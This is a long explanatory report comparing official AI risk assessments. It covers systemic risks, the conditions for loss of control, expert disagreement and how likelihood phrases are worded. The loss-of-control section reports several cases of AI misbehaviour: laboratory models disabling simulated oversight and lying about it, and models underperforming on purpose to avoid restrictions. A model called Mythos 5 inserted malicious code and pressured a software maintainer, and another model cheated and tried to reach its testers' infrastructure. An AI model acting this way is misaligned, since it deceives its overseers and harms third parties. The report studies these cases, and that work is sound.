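Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated output too much and to discount information that contradicts it. Researchers have also found it in aviation, among people using automated systems that don't involve AI. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI system, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If an organisation relies on employees to catch an AI system's mistakes, the design of the correction form may therefore matter as much as the employees' expertise.

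AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, and some of these apps have tens of millions of users. Experts disagree about their effects. Some researchers have found that heavy users are lonelier and see other people less, some have found that chatbots reduce loneliness, and others have found no measurable effect on social health. These findings are hard to interpret, partly because lonely people may be more likely to become heavy users.

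OpenAI found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of its weekly users, and signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07%. ChatGPT had roughly 700 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent about a million people and about 490,000. Neither figure shows that ChatGPT harmed anyone, since some users would have had these problems anyway. Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem, and they describe the evidence on AI companions as early and mixed.

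### Market concentration and single points of failure

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 expresses much more confidence that a few companies dominate AI than that this will cause a disaster. It describes a consensus that concentration is high and explains it mainly by cost. Most of today's language models are transformers. Training the first transformer cost about $930 in 2017, while training Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $191 million in 2023. Once a company has paid for training, each additional query costs it little, so a company with many customers can charge less than a small rival.

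Cloud computing is also concentrated in a few companies. The 2025 edition gives the combined market share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google as 67% in its text and as over three quarters in a chart caption. Either figure would leave most customers dependent on three suppliers.

Dependence on a few suppliers or models can spread a single fault widely, and it can cause harm even when nothing is faulty. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes banks that make similar choices because they all rely on the same model. If the model advises every bank to sell the same asset on the same day, the advice might be sensible for any one bank, but the combined sales could cause a crash.

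Using several suppliers may not remove single points of failure. Bengio and colleagues (2026), who discuss them as a challenge for risk management, cite research suggesting that models from different developers can process information in similar ways and so share weaknesses.

The 2025 edition relies on scenarios to describe the harm itself, and acknowledges that researchers have no established method for predicting how a failure would spread from one sector to another. A regulator can therefore measure how many hospitals depend on one model, but can't yet work out what would happen if that model failed.

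### The global research divide

The evidence on the research divide is similar. The 2025 edition reports that US developers produced 56% of notable AI models in 2023. The 2026 edition reports a US share of 64.5% for 2024 and a Chinese share of 24.2%. The main reason is again the cost of computing power. A top-tier chip cost $20,000–30,000 in late 2024, and training a leading model takes thousands or tens of thousands of them.

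Researchers in poorer countries mostly have to adapt models built by others, and these models tend to work less well in languages that are rare in the training data. Workers in poorer countries also do much of the industry's least attractive work, such as labeling data and screening content, sometimes including graphic material that can cause post-traumatic stress disorder.

The 2025 edition says the divide is likely to widen further, and most of its uncertainty is about remedies. India's pool of skilled AI workers has grown by 263% since 2016, but there is no evidence that training programmes lead poorer countries to produce significant models of their own. The edition also does not estimate how much income or independence these countries stand to lose.

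### How far the reports follow systemic risks

The 2025 edition contains the worst outcome for jobs in either full edition, which is that automation might leave little work available to people. It calls this possibility controversial and does not discuss what would then happen to society. Gina Raimondo, the former US commerce secretary who runs RAISE US, went further when she told Boak that unemployment could reach a level that "could destabilize our country and our democracy".

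Even the measured harm from job loss is more serious than the word "disruption" suggests. According to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, people who lose their jobs involuntarily are 50–100% more likely to die in the following year and 10–15% more likely in each of the next 20 years. If AI displaced five million workers, of whom 0.5% would normally die each year, these estimates would imply roughly 60,000 to 100,000 additional deaths over 21 years. The real number could be much lower, because the estimates come from past layoffs and many of the people affected in 2026 seem never to have been hired. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition attempts such a calculation, and the 2026 section on jobs omits the mortality figures.

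The 2025 edition explicitly connects only one systemic risk, market concentration, to catastrophe. Its section on loss of control notes that AI could have catastrophic consequences without any loss of control, and cites the section on concentration and single points of failure as an example. That section describes simultaneous failures across several industries, but not how many people they might kill or whether society could recover.

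In its discussion of autonomy, the 2026 edition includes the idea that small effects could build up into larger ones. This idea comes from *Two Types of AI Existential Risk: Decisive and Accumulative*, a paper by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who is one of the edition's writers. The edition describes the larger effects only as "broader societal impacts".

The sections on loss of control, by contrast, mention human extinction, although the 2025 edition acknowledges that researchers have described the routes to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". Comparing the worst outcomes under the two headings therefore means comparing harms that economists and psychologists can measure with the worst scenarios AI researchers can imagine.

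There is a reasonable case for stopping earlier with systemic risks. Societies have recovered from mass unemployment before, and a government that sees it coming can retrain people or pay them benefits. But that argument assumes that people will have other work to do, or that governments will still have reason to support people whose work they no longer need. Neither would be certain if AI came to do nearly all work, and economists disagree most about that scenario.

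## What the reports say about loss of control, and where experts disagree

None of the official assessments reports a case of active loss of control, in which AI systems act to reduce human control. The assessments rely instead on an argument about the conditions under which it could happen. Bengio and colleagues trace experts' disagreement to three parts of that argument: what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them. Test results from the second half of 2026 have made some of the conditions harder to dismiss.

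### The conditions for active loss of control

In its 2023 discussion paper, the UK government wrote that humans would lose control of an AI system only if it were disposed to take actions that reduce human control and capable enough to succeed despite countermeasures. The result would be catastrophic only if the system also had some control over something with large effects, such as military or financial systems.

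In Annex A, on threats to human existence, GO-Science made control over something like weapons or finance a condition from the start. The system would also have to be able to defeat countermeasures and, in the misalignment pathway, avoid being switched off. Annex A requires less in another respect, because GO-Science thought the harm could come from "unintended side effects" as well as from dangerous goals, so the system might not need any disposition to reduce human control.

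The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* lists two conditions for loss of control, much like those in the discussion paper. Bengio and colleagues added a third in 2026, about the system's surroundings.

| Assessment | What the system can do | What it tends to do | What it has access to |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, discussion paper | Succeed despite countermeasures | Act to reduce human control | Military, financial or similar systems (only for a catastrophe) |
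| UK government, Annex A (threats to human existence) | Defeat countermeasures | No separate condition | Weapons, finance or similar systems |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Undermine human control | Use that ability | No separate condition |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Undermine human control | Use that ability harmfully | A setting with the access and opportunity to cause harm |

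Bengio and colleagues' third condition covers how important the system's surroundings are, what it can reach from there, and what its operators permit it to do. A system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. This condition matters in practice because people other than the developer can influence it. For example, a power company that can't change a model's goals can still refuse to let it run the grid.

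All three conditions in the 2026 edition have to hold together, so disagreements about each one compound. If one expert gives each condition an 80% chance, assuming the others hold, and a second expert gives each a 20% chance, the first would put the chance of all three at about 51% and the second at 0.8%.

### Whether AI systems will be capable enough

The 2025 edition lists ten abilities that could help an AI system undermine human control, and the 2026 edition lists seven. Both lists include deceiving people, persuading them, carrying out long plans independently and making copies of itself. They also include situational awareness, which is a system's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as the fact that someone is testing it. These terms refer only to a system's behaviour and its effects. If a model systematically produces false beliefs in people, it counts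 as deceptive whether or not it is conscious.

According to Bengio and colleagues, a system would have to combine several of these abilities over a long period in the real world to cause a loss of control. But experts don't agree on which combination would be enough, so nobody can measure how close a given model is. If a new model is better at deception but no better at copying itself, evaluators can report both results without knowing how much the danger has grown.

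Some experts think AI will never acquire the abilities that loss of control would require. In 2023, GO-Science asked experts when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) might first arrive. Their answers ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. GO-Science warned that many who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, and that companies competing for investment had reason to make their models sound powerful. Independent experts generally couldn't examine the models' inner workings, so the people who knew most about the models often had the most reason to exaggerate.

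GO-Science pointed out that a model could pose serious risks without being AGI, if it far surpassed people at some tasks but lagged behind them at others.

According to the 2025 edition, nobody can rule out that AI will become capable enough to escape control within several years if it advances extremely rapidly, but this is unlikely if progress is slower.

### Whether AI systems would act against human control

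Someone could instruct an AI system to resist control. The 2025 edition warns that, without adequate safeguards, one motivated person with a capable enough system might succeed, though there is little evidence about how many people would want to try. Most of the debate is about systems that would resist control without being told to.

The argument in the discussion paper has four steps:

1. Developers do not yet know how to ensure that an AI system pursues only the goals they intend.
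2. Researchers have seen AI systems pursue unintended goals in the laboratory.
3. Many possible unintended goals would be easier to achieve with less human control.
4. A system that consistently acts to achieve its goals might therefore act to reduce human control.

A study described in the 2025 edition provides experimental evidence for the second step. People with little time rated an AI system's summaries of texts, and the system was trained on their ratings. The researchers wanted accurate summaries, but this training rewarded summaries that looked accurate to hurried raters. The summaries became increasingly false but convincing, and many contained fake quotations that the raters believed.

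It is unclear whether such problems will get worse. People find it harder to judge AI systems' work as tasks become more complex, and some evidence suggests that more capable systems find more ways to earn rewards they don't deserve. But training with human feedback has greatly reduced some kinds of misbehaviour, such as offensive answers, and AI tools can help people give feedback more quickly or accurately.

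For the third step, the 2025 edition uses the example of an AI system whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The system would have a reason to resist shutdown even without a fear of death because, as one researcher put it, "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead." Some mathematical models support the same conclusion for a wide range of goals.

These mathematical models have a serious weakness, which the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* also noted in 2024. Most of them assume that a system learns its goal at random, but developers have a lot of influence over what it learns. Similarly, most random piles of bricks would collapse, but few buildings do because people design them to stand. Researchers also can't directly observe a "goal" inside a general-purpose AI system, so they can't easily check whether the mathematics applies to it.

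Situational awareness makes it harder to settle the matter with tests. An AI system that can tell when people are watching might learn to behave well only then. The 2025 edition compares this to a dog that learns to stay off the sofa only when its owner is home to scold it. When the edition came out, researchers had studied this kind of hidden misalignment mainly in artificial settings and had little evidence about how likely it was in practice.

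### Whether people could stop them

Even if AI systems become capable and misaligned, people may be able to stop them. Bengio and colleagues report that some sceptics expect monitoring to identify and prevent dangerous behaviour. The 2025 edition partly supports this view. A system would have to be more capable to get past better safeguards, and progress in AI can also improve the safeguards, since people can use some AI systems to help oversee others.

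GO-Science found that experts disagreed about whether developers could build reliable ways to shut down future systems, whether a model would develop a goal of avoiding shutdown, and how well people could contain it. Some thought future models would probably be good at manipulating users into carrying out physical tasks. If so, keeping a model away from machinery would not be enough to contain it.

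Companies might also leave good safeguards unused. According to Bengio and colleagues, companies that deploy AI may face pressure to spend less on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop. A company might then give a system more access than is safe, even if its engineers know how to restrict that access.

Losing control of AI, even permanently, would not necessarily be catastrophic. The interim edition points out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. The comparison is less reassuring for advanced AI, because an ordinary virus can't work out a new plan when people try to remove it.

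### The three expert positions

The 2025 edition sorts experts into three groups. Some consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and some give it a modest likelihood but think it deserves attention because it could be so severe. The edition does not give the size of each group.

An expert needs to reject only one condition to consider loss of control implausible. The two grounds in the 2026 edition are that AI systems will never become capable enough and that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. Someone who relies on the first could think monitoring is a waste of money, but the second depends on companies paying for it.

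Experts who think loss of control is likely have to accept all the conditions. The condition about goals is especially important to them, because powerful AI would be much less worrying if developers could reliably choose its goals. The discussion paper cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the view that AI systems will by default become disposed to reduce human control.

The middle group's position depends least on any one condition being true. Its members can agree with the sceptics that AI will probably remain controllable and still want governments to prepare, because the harm would be so great if they were wrong.

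Some critics fall outside the three groups because they doubt that anyone can assess such scenarios. The discussion paper cites an essay by the linguist Emily Bender for this view, and Annex A reports a similar concern that hypothetical capabilities are hard to test independently. The interim edition partly supports these critics, since it found no agreed method for assessing how likely loss of control was. If they are right, there is as little basis for calling loss of control implausible as there is for calling it likely.

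The groups have changed from one edition to the next. The middle group gave loss of control a low likelihood in the interim edition and a "modest" one in the 2025 edition. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) repeated the newer wording. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues described only two groups, those who consider loss of control implausible and those who consider it likely enough to merit attention. The second group includes both people who expect to lose control of AI and people who think it improbable but worth preparing for.

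To show that many experts worry about losing control, the discussion paper cites a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did more than 100 professors of AI. But the interim edition noted that the statement does not explicitly mention loss of control. Some signatories may have been thinking of terrorists who use AI to design a virus.

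The discussion paper names Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as prominent scientists concerned about catastrophic loss of control. The 2026 edition, which Bengio chaired, cites an article by both men among the works that treat human extinction as plausible. It also gives the sceptics' reasons, though only in a single sentence, and is clear about what current systems cannot do.

### The objection that the subject distracts from present harms

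Some experts argue that attention to loss of control comes at the expense of harms that AI already causes. The discussion paper mentions this objection and cites an essay by Bender, who calls in its title for a focus on real harm over "End-of-Humanity Hype". The objection is about priorities, so someone could accept every condition for loss of control and still agree with it. For example, a government with only ten AI specialists can't have all ten investigate both biased hiring software and machines that might one day resist shutdown.

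Annex A responds that work on present harms and work on future risks overlap. Future risks will include more acute versions of today's, so measures against today's harms are likely to be good preparation for some future ones. Governments can also learn from present harms which measures work. In the same paragraph, GO-Science also warned that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient".

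Accepting this argument means accepting much of the objection, because it is mainly a reason to start with present harms. It also applies only to "some" future risks. A company that limits what its AI agents can do, so that they don't delete customers' files by mistake, will be better prepared for an agent that misbehaves on purpose. But removing prejudice from its training data will teach it much less about detecting a model that behaves well only during tests.

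The 2025 edition gives a reason not to put off work on the rarer problem. If AI advances extremely rapidly and hidden misalignment is common, governments that wait for clear evidence may not have enough time to prepare. That argument depends on both conditions, and the edition does not claim that either will hold.

### How the evidence changed from 2023 to December 2026

In October 2023, the discussion paper reported only early signs of the abilities relevant to loss of control. Language models could keep up a lie in simple games, and larger models lied more persuasively. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a model that favoured one opinion, and they agreed with it considerably more often afterwards. But AI agents failed at most tasks and often got stuck in loops, and no system could copy itself and survive on its own.

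The interim edition of May 2024 called the risk of losing control of current systems negligible. By January 2025, testers working for OpenAI had found that its o1 model had the basic abilities for simple scheming, meaning it could pursue a goal by evading human oversight. According to the 2025 edition, experts still agreed that existing systems were not capable enough to pose a meaningful risk of active loss of control.

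The laboratory results in the 2026 edition are more worrying. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Other models scored unusually low on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In some experiments, leading models had also begun to recognise reliably that they were being tested.

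Bengio and colleagues nevertheless concluded that current systems could not cause loss of control. The worrying behaviour appeared in specific laboratory settings, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably complete some of the steps needed to copy themselves, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reached a compatible result in December 2025 in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted to, but it had no evidence that they spontaneously tried to do so or to copy themselves.

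AI agents' difficulty with long tasks may not last. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of the tasks agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that pace continued, the length would more than triple within a year.

AISI's cybersecurity tests accidentally produced new evidence about how models tend to behave. In July 2026, AISI (2026) discovered that models had acted against real people outside the tests. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a piece of software and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

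Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the test in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, which suggests that it was not merely mistaken. Models from other companies produced similar results, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

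The incident is better evidence of how models behave than the experiments in which researchers told a model to succeed at all costs, because AISI had not set out to provoke an attack on outsiders. But it falls well short of loss of control, because Mythos 5 attacked third parties during a hacking test rather than trying to escape from its operators, and AISI was able to strengthen its security afterwards.

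In another case that AISI described, a model did act against the people testing it. AISI had set up a test incorrectly, which made the task impossible. The model tried persistently to cheat, and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing infrastructure. The attempt triggered a security alert but did no damage.

That alert is somewhat reassuring for sceptics who rely on monitoring. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that help people catch a misbehaving AI agent, using AISI's pre-release tests of advanced models, and found that many are weakening, some faster than expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one advanced AI agent typically monitors another by reviewing its actions and the text in which it plans them. Järviniemi and colleagues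 suggest that invalid justifications like those Mythos 5 gave could make monitoring harder.

In 2023, GO-Science had placed a related problem in one of its scenarios for 2030. A company releases a system that it calls AGI, and the system passes the agreed safety checks. The evaluators are not sure whether the results reflect how the system really behaves or whether it is hiding something because it has recognised the test.

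## The words the reports use for likelihood

The phrase "highly unlikely" appears in two of the British papers of October 2023. In Annex B, the UK government called it highly unlikely that open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify, would overtake the leading commercial models by 2025. In Annex A, GO-Science wrote that many experts considered it highly unlikely that AI could threaten human existence. In Annex B the phrase is the analysts' own judgement and probably means a chance of 10–20%. Annex A gives the experts' opinion, with no indication of what percentage they had in mind.

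### Four kinds of statement about likelihood

A calibrated phrase stands for a published range of percentages. When the UK government wrote in Annex B that generative AI would "almost certainly" keep making attacks easier for less sophisticated attackers, it probably meant a chance of at least 95%. Readers can use these ranges to check analysts' judgement against events. One surprise is weak evidence of poor judgement, but if analysts call 20 events "unlikely", meaning a 25–35% chance, about five to seven of them should happen. If 15 happen, the analysts' judgement was poor.

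In the sentence about "many experts" in Annex A, GO-Science claims only that the experts hold the view. It could have described their view correctly even if the view is wrong. The choice between "many" and "most" also matters, because only "most" means more than half. GO-Science wrote that "most experts" it spoke to thought policy intervention would be needed, but that "many" considered an existential threat highly unlikely. It may not have found a majority for the second view, or it may not have counted.

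GO-Science also wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat. This means only that nobody has shown the threat to be impossible, so someone who puts the chance at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 60% could both agree with it.

Saying that a risk cannot be ruled out can still have practical consequences. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. GO-Science, which was not writing a policy paper, did not link its own sentence to any action.

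The weakest statements contain only "could", "may" or "plausible". In Annex A, GO-Science wrote that job losses and the automation of financial markets could cause social and geopolitical instability. Such a statement doesn't imply that the author looked for evidence against it. Bengio and colleagues call it "plausible" that AI progress will slow down by 2030, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Those possibilities cover nearly every outcome, and "plausible" doesn't indicate which is more likely.

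### The probability yardstick in Annex B

The UK government printed this table at the end of Annex B:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The table is the probability yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a British official who sets standards for intelligence analysis. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the government also uses the yardstick to score the likelihood of malicious risks such as terrorist attacks.

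The ranges leave gaps, so an analyst who thinks an event has a 22% chance has to choose the phrase for the range just above or just below. The width of the lowest range is a more serious limitation for catastrophic risks. A 4% chance of human extinction and a 0.004% chance would both count as a "remote chance", although the first is a thousand times greater.

Annex B has no sentence explaining how to apply the table. But six of its seven phrases appear in the text, and the paper draws on intelligence assessments, so the analysts probably followed it. If they did, they made these forecasts, among others, for the period to 2025:

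- a 95–100% chance that dependence on physical supply chains would still hinder terrorists who wanted to use generative AI for sophisticated physical attacks
- an 80–90% chance that criminals' use of AI would make fraud, ransomware and other crimes more frequent and sophisticated
- a 55–75% chance that activists and lone actors would use generative AI for ideological, political or personal purposes
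- a 40–50% chance that generative AI would speed up the development of some other technologies, such as quantum computing
- a 25–35% chance that generative AI would fully automate computer hacking

Some uses of "likely" in Annex B don't fit the table. The analysts wrote that generative AI was "more likely" to amplify existing risks than to create new ones, which compares two outcomes without giving the probability of either. They also wrote that physical risks "will likely rise". On the yardstick, that means a 55–75% chance that these risks will increase, but it doesn't give the chance that an AI system in a power station will fail.

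The analysts did not use the calibrated phrases for risks to political systems and societies. They wrote that these risks, which include the manipulation and deception of populations, "will increase in likelihood to 2025" and become as significant as digital risks. This tells readers that the risks will become more likely but not how likely they are, since the wording would fit a rise from 1% to 2% as well as one from 40% to 80%.

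Annex B does contain a ranking. The analysts judged digital risks, such as cyberattacks and fraud, to be both the most likely and the most harmful up to 2025. They also listed the six most significant risks that could materialise in that period:

- cyberattacks
- new digital vulnerabilities in systems that use AI
- erosion of trust in information
- political and societal influence
- insecure use and misuse
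- instructions for weapons

None of the six is a loss-of-control scenario, though the analysts looked only about 18 months ahead. The list does include some structural risk. Under insecure use, the analysts warned that organisations might come to rely too much on fragile supply chains controlled by a few firms, and that one large organisation's inappropriate use of AI could set off a chain of failures. They used no calibrated phrase for either.

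### "Highly unlikely" in Annex A

On the yardstick, "highly unlikely" means a 10–20% chance. If the summary of Annex A used the phrase in that sense, it would mean that many experts saw a 10–20% chance that AI could threaten human existence. GO-Science defined an existential risk as one of human extinction or societal collapse, so it would be extraordinary for a government to publish that estimate and then describe the risk as improbable.

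There is some reason to read the phrase this way. The same yardstick appears in Annex A, and GO-Science used several of its phrases elsewhere in the paper. For instance, GO-Science considered it "almost certain" that frontier models would become more capable over the next few years if developers kept their access to data, computing power, money and skills. An official following the table should have described a chance below 5% as a "remote chance".

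There is stronger evidence that the paper's wording does not follow the yardstick. The yardstick appears by itself after the last numbered paragraph of Annex A, and the paper never says that its wording follows it. In the body of the paper, GO-Science described the same opinion differently, writing that many experts saw "very low likelihood and few plausible routes" to an existential threat. "Very low likelihood" is not on the yardstick, and few people would use it for a one-in-five chance of extinction. Most of the experts also came from universities and AI companies, and had no obvious reason to use the vocabulary of British intelligence. GO-Science would have had to ask them for percentages and convert the answers, and it does not report doing so.

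Annex A doesn't show that either the British government or the experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10–20%. The paper doesn't support a figure below 5% either. "Very low" could mean 3% to one expert and one in a million to another.

Even with an agreed percentage, it would be unclear what the figure referred to. The sentence before the experts' opinion concerns future AI that is "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". If the experts meant the danger from AI that already had one of these problems, the overall danger would be smaller than their estimate. For example, if there were a 10% chance of such AI and a 15% chance that it would then threaten human existence, the overall chance would be 1.5%. On the yardstick, 15% is "highly unlikely" and 1.5% is a "remote chance".

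The summary and the body also describe slightly different dangers. The body mentions AI that is misaligned or inadequately controlled, while the summary adds misuse, which could include a terrorist using AI to design a virus. Neither passage gives a date, though a government would need to respond very differently to a 1% chance by 2030 than to a 1% chance by 2200.

### "Many experts" on both sides

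The UK government's discussion paper reports that many experts think the likelihood of loss of control is very low. In the next sentence, it reports that many experts worry that losing control of advanced AI is "a real possibility" and could be permanent and catastrophic.

The two sentences may not describe opposing camps, since someone who puts the chance at 2% could call it both very low and a real possibility. Even if the camps are separate, "many" doesn't show which is larger. The paper's conclusion also replaces "many" with "some" when describing those who thought loss of control very improbable. The officials give no count for either word, so the change may be only a matter of drafting, but someone who reads just the conclusion will get a different impression of expert opinion.

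The discussion paper also calls catastrophic loss of control a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". "Hypothetical" means that it has not happened, which does not make it improbable. Astronomers can estimate the probability of an asteroid strike on a modern city, for example, even though that is hypothetical too.

The officials were much more direct about misuse. They wrote in their own voice, and in almost the same words as Annex B, that frontier AI would "almost certainly" continue to lower the barriers for less sophisticated attackers. This is a modest claim, and it is much easier to be almost certain of it than to be certain that a catastrophic attack will follow. The officials may have thought misuse far more probable than loss of control, but the phrase doesn't establish that. A fair comparison would set catastrophic misuse against catastrophic loss of control, and they attached no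 calibrated phrase to either.

### Describing a spread of views

The International AI Safety Report relies heavily on describing what experts believe. The 2025 edition, for example, sorts experts into three groups by their views on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues also report that some economists expect new work to make up for lost jobs, while others argue that widespread automation could significantly lower employment and wages.

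Reporting disagreement among experts preserves information that an average would lose. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another five put it at 49%. The average is 25%, which is "unlikely" on the yardstick, but none of the ten experts believes the chance is 25%. A policymaker would do better to know that the experts disagree sharply and to find out why.

But describing the spread works well only if readers also learn how many people hold each view. If 95 experts choose 1% and five choose 49%, a writer could truthfully report that some experts think a catastrophe very unlikely and others think it about as likely as not. The 2025 edition doesn't give the number of experts in each of its groups on loss of control, and Bengio and colleagues' summary doesn't give the number of economists who hold each view.

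Bengio and colleagues also make some judgements of their own, such as that AI "will likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks. They don't attach a percentage to "likely". A British intelligence analyst might read it as 55–75%, while a reader untrained in such scales might read it as anything above 50%.

### The two scales used for climate change

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose procedures inspired the rules for the International AI Safety Report, has a more formal system. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a consistent way for authors to express uncertainty. The IPCC's *Technical Summary* explains the two separate measures that resulted.

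Confidence is a judgement about how well founded a finding is, based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree. Authors express it in words, from "very low" to "very high". Likelihood is a probability, and each phrase for it stands for a numerical range. "Unlikely" means 0–33%, for example, and "very unlikely" means 0–10%.

Likelihood and confidence can vary independently. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can say with very high confidence that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about two football teams might also give each a 50% chance of winning, but with very low confidence, and would change the figure after hearing that one team's goalkeeper was injured. The IPCC's system lets authors report both likelihood and confidence in one sentence. Its fifth assessment found it likely, with high confidence,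 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by 1.5–4.5°C.

Official assessments of AI often mix likelihood with confidence. GO-Science wrote that there was insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat, which is closer to a statement of confidence, and added that many experts saw the threat as highly unlikely, which is a statement of likelihood. It could have used the IPCC's vocabulary to write something clearer, such as "very unlikely, with low confidence". That would have warned ministers that the estimate might be badly wrong in either direction.

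The distinction between likelihood and confidence matters when comparing systemic risk with loss of control, because the evidence for the two differs so much in quality. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some risks have robust empirical evidence, while the case for risks that depend on future AI capabilities rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They don't rate their confidence in the evidence for each risk. Without such a rating, a reader can easily take thin evidence as a sign that loss of control is improbable, or good data on hiring as a sign that mass unemployment is probable.

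Copying the IPCC's scales would not remove all the confusion, because the people who write and read its reports have had persistent difficulty with how confidence and likelihood relate to each other. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine De Bruin and colleagues surveyed IPCC authors from different disciplines to find out how they interpret the recommended language. Since even IPCC authors have had trouble with these terms, a minister who reads only the summary can hardly be expected to know the scale by heart.

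The British and IPCC scales also conflict. An event with a 3% chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, but a "remote chance" on the British yardstick, where "unlikely" begins at 25%. A climate scientist and an intelligence analyst who both read that an AI disaster was "unlikely" could therefore each apply an official definition correctly and reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

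### Whether any sentence ranks the two risks by likelihood

None of the three British papers calls systemic risk more or less likely than loss of control, and neither does Bengio and colleagues' executive summary. The table shows how the documents express the likelihood of each risk.

| Document | Systemic risk | Loss of control or existential threat |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, discussion paper | Effects on labour markets are "uncertain and shapeable" | Many experts think the likelihood very low; many see a real possibility |
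| UK government, Annex A | Job losses and automated markets could cause instability | Not enough evidence to rule it out; many experts think it highly unlikely |
| UK government, Annex B | Reliance on a few suppliers may grow | Not among the most significant risks to 2025 |
| Bengio and colleagues, executive summary | AI will likely automate many cognitive tasks; economists disagree about jobs | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities |

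Annex A comes closest to a ranking by likelihood when it describes critics who worry that attention will move away from "more immediate and certain risks". This is the critics' view, not GO-Science's, and it compares an existential threat with present harms in general. Many of those harms, such as fraud and disinformation, are misuse rather than systemic risk.

Bengio and colleagues draw a similar contrast, writing that some risks already cause documented harm while others "remain more uncertain but could be severe". They don't say in that sentence which risks belong in which group. Systemic risks would fall into both, because economists can already measure slower hiring of young workers but not a permanent collapse in the demand for labour.

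The last row of the table doesn't show which risk is more likely, even though "will likely automate" sounds much more probable than anything in the next column. Automating tasks is only a step towards mass unemployment, and the statement about current systems gives no probability for future ones. Suppose AI has a 70% chance of automating a wide range of cognitive tasks and, if it does, a 5% chance of causing lasting mass unemployment. The chance of that outcome is then 3.5%. An expert who accepted those figures and put active loss of control at 5% could agree with every sentence in the row and still consider loss of control more likely than lasting mass unemployment.

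## Why the assessments give no probabilities

The British government puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic within five years at 5–25%. It also publishes probability ranges for floods, nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks, but not for mass unemployment caused by AI or for AI systems escaping human control. The government routinely puts numbers on disasters, using a method it designed for comparing very different dangers, so a general reluctance to do so can't explain the omission.

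### How the UK scores other risks

The UK government's main public list of dangers is the *National Risk Register* (2025), which covers 89 risks and is based on a classified assessment. For each risk, officials consult experts and write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk after discounting highly unlikely variations. The responsible department then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the next two years for malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, or in the next five years for all other risks.

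Writing the scenario first makes clear what the percentage refers to. For example, the pandemic figure in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) is the chance of a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill. That chance is much lower than the chance of any new disease breaking out.

Departments also score the harm in seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combine the results into one impact score. Likelihood and impact each have a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the likelihood bands and two of the impact measures.

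| Score | Likelihood | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The register's three lowest likelihood bands divide what the probability yardstick calls a "remote chance", so readers can tell a 4% chance from a 0.1% chance. Officials also rate their confidence in each score and draw the uncertainty as lines extending from the risk's dot on a chart. This lets them publish an estimate while showing that it might be badly wrong.

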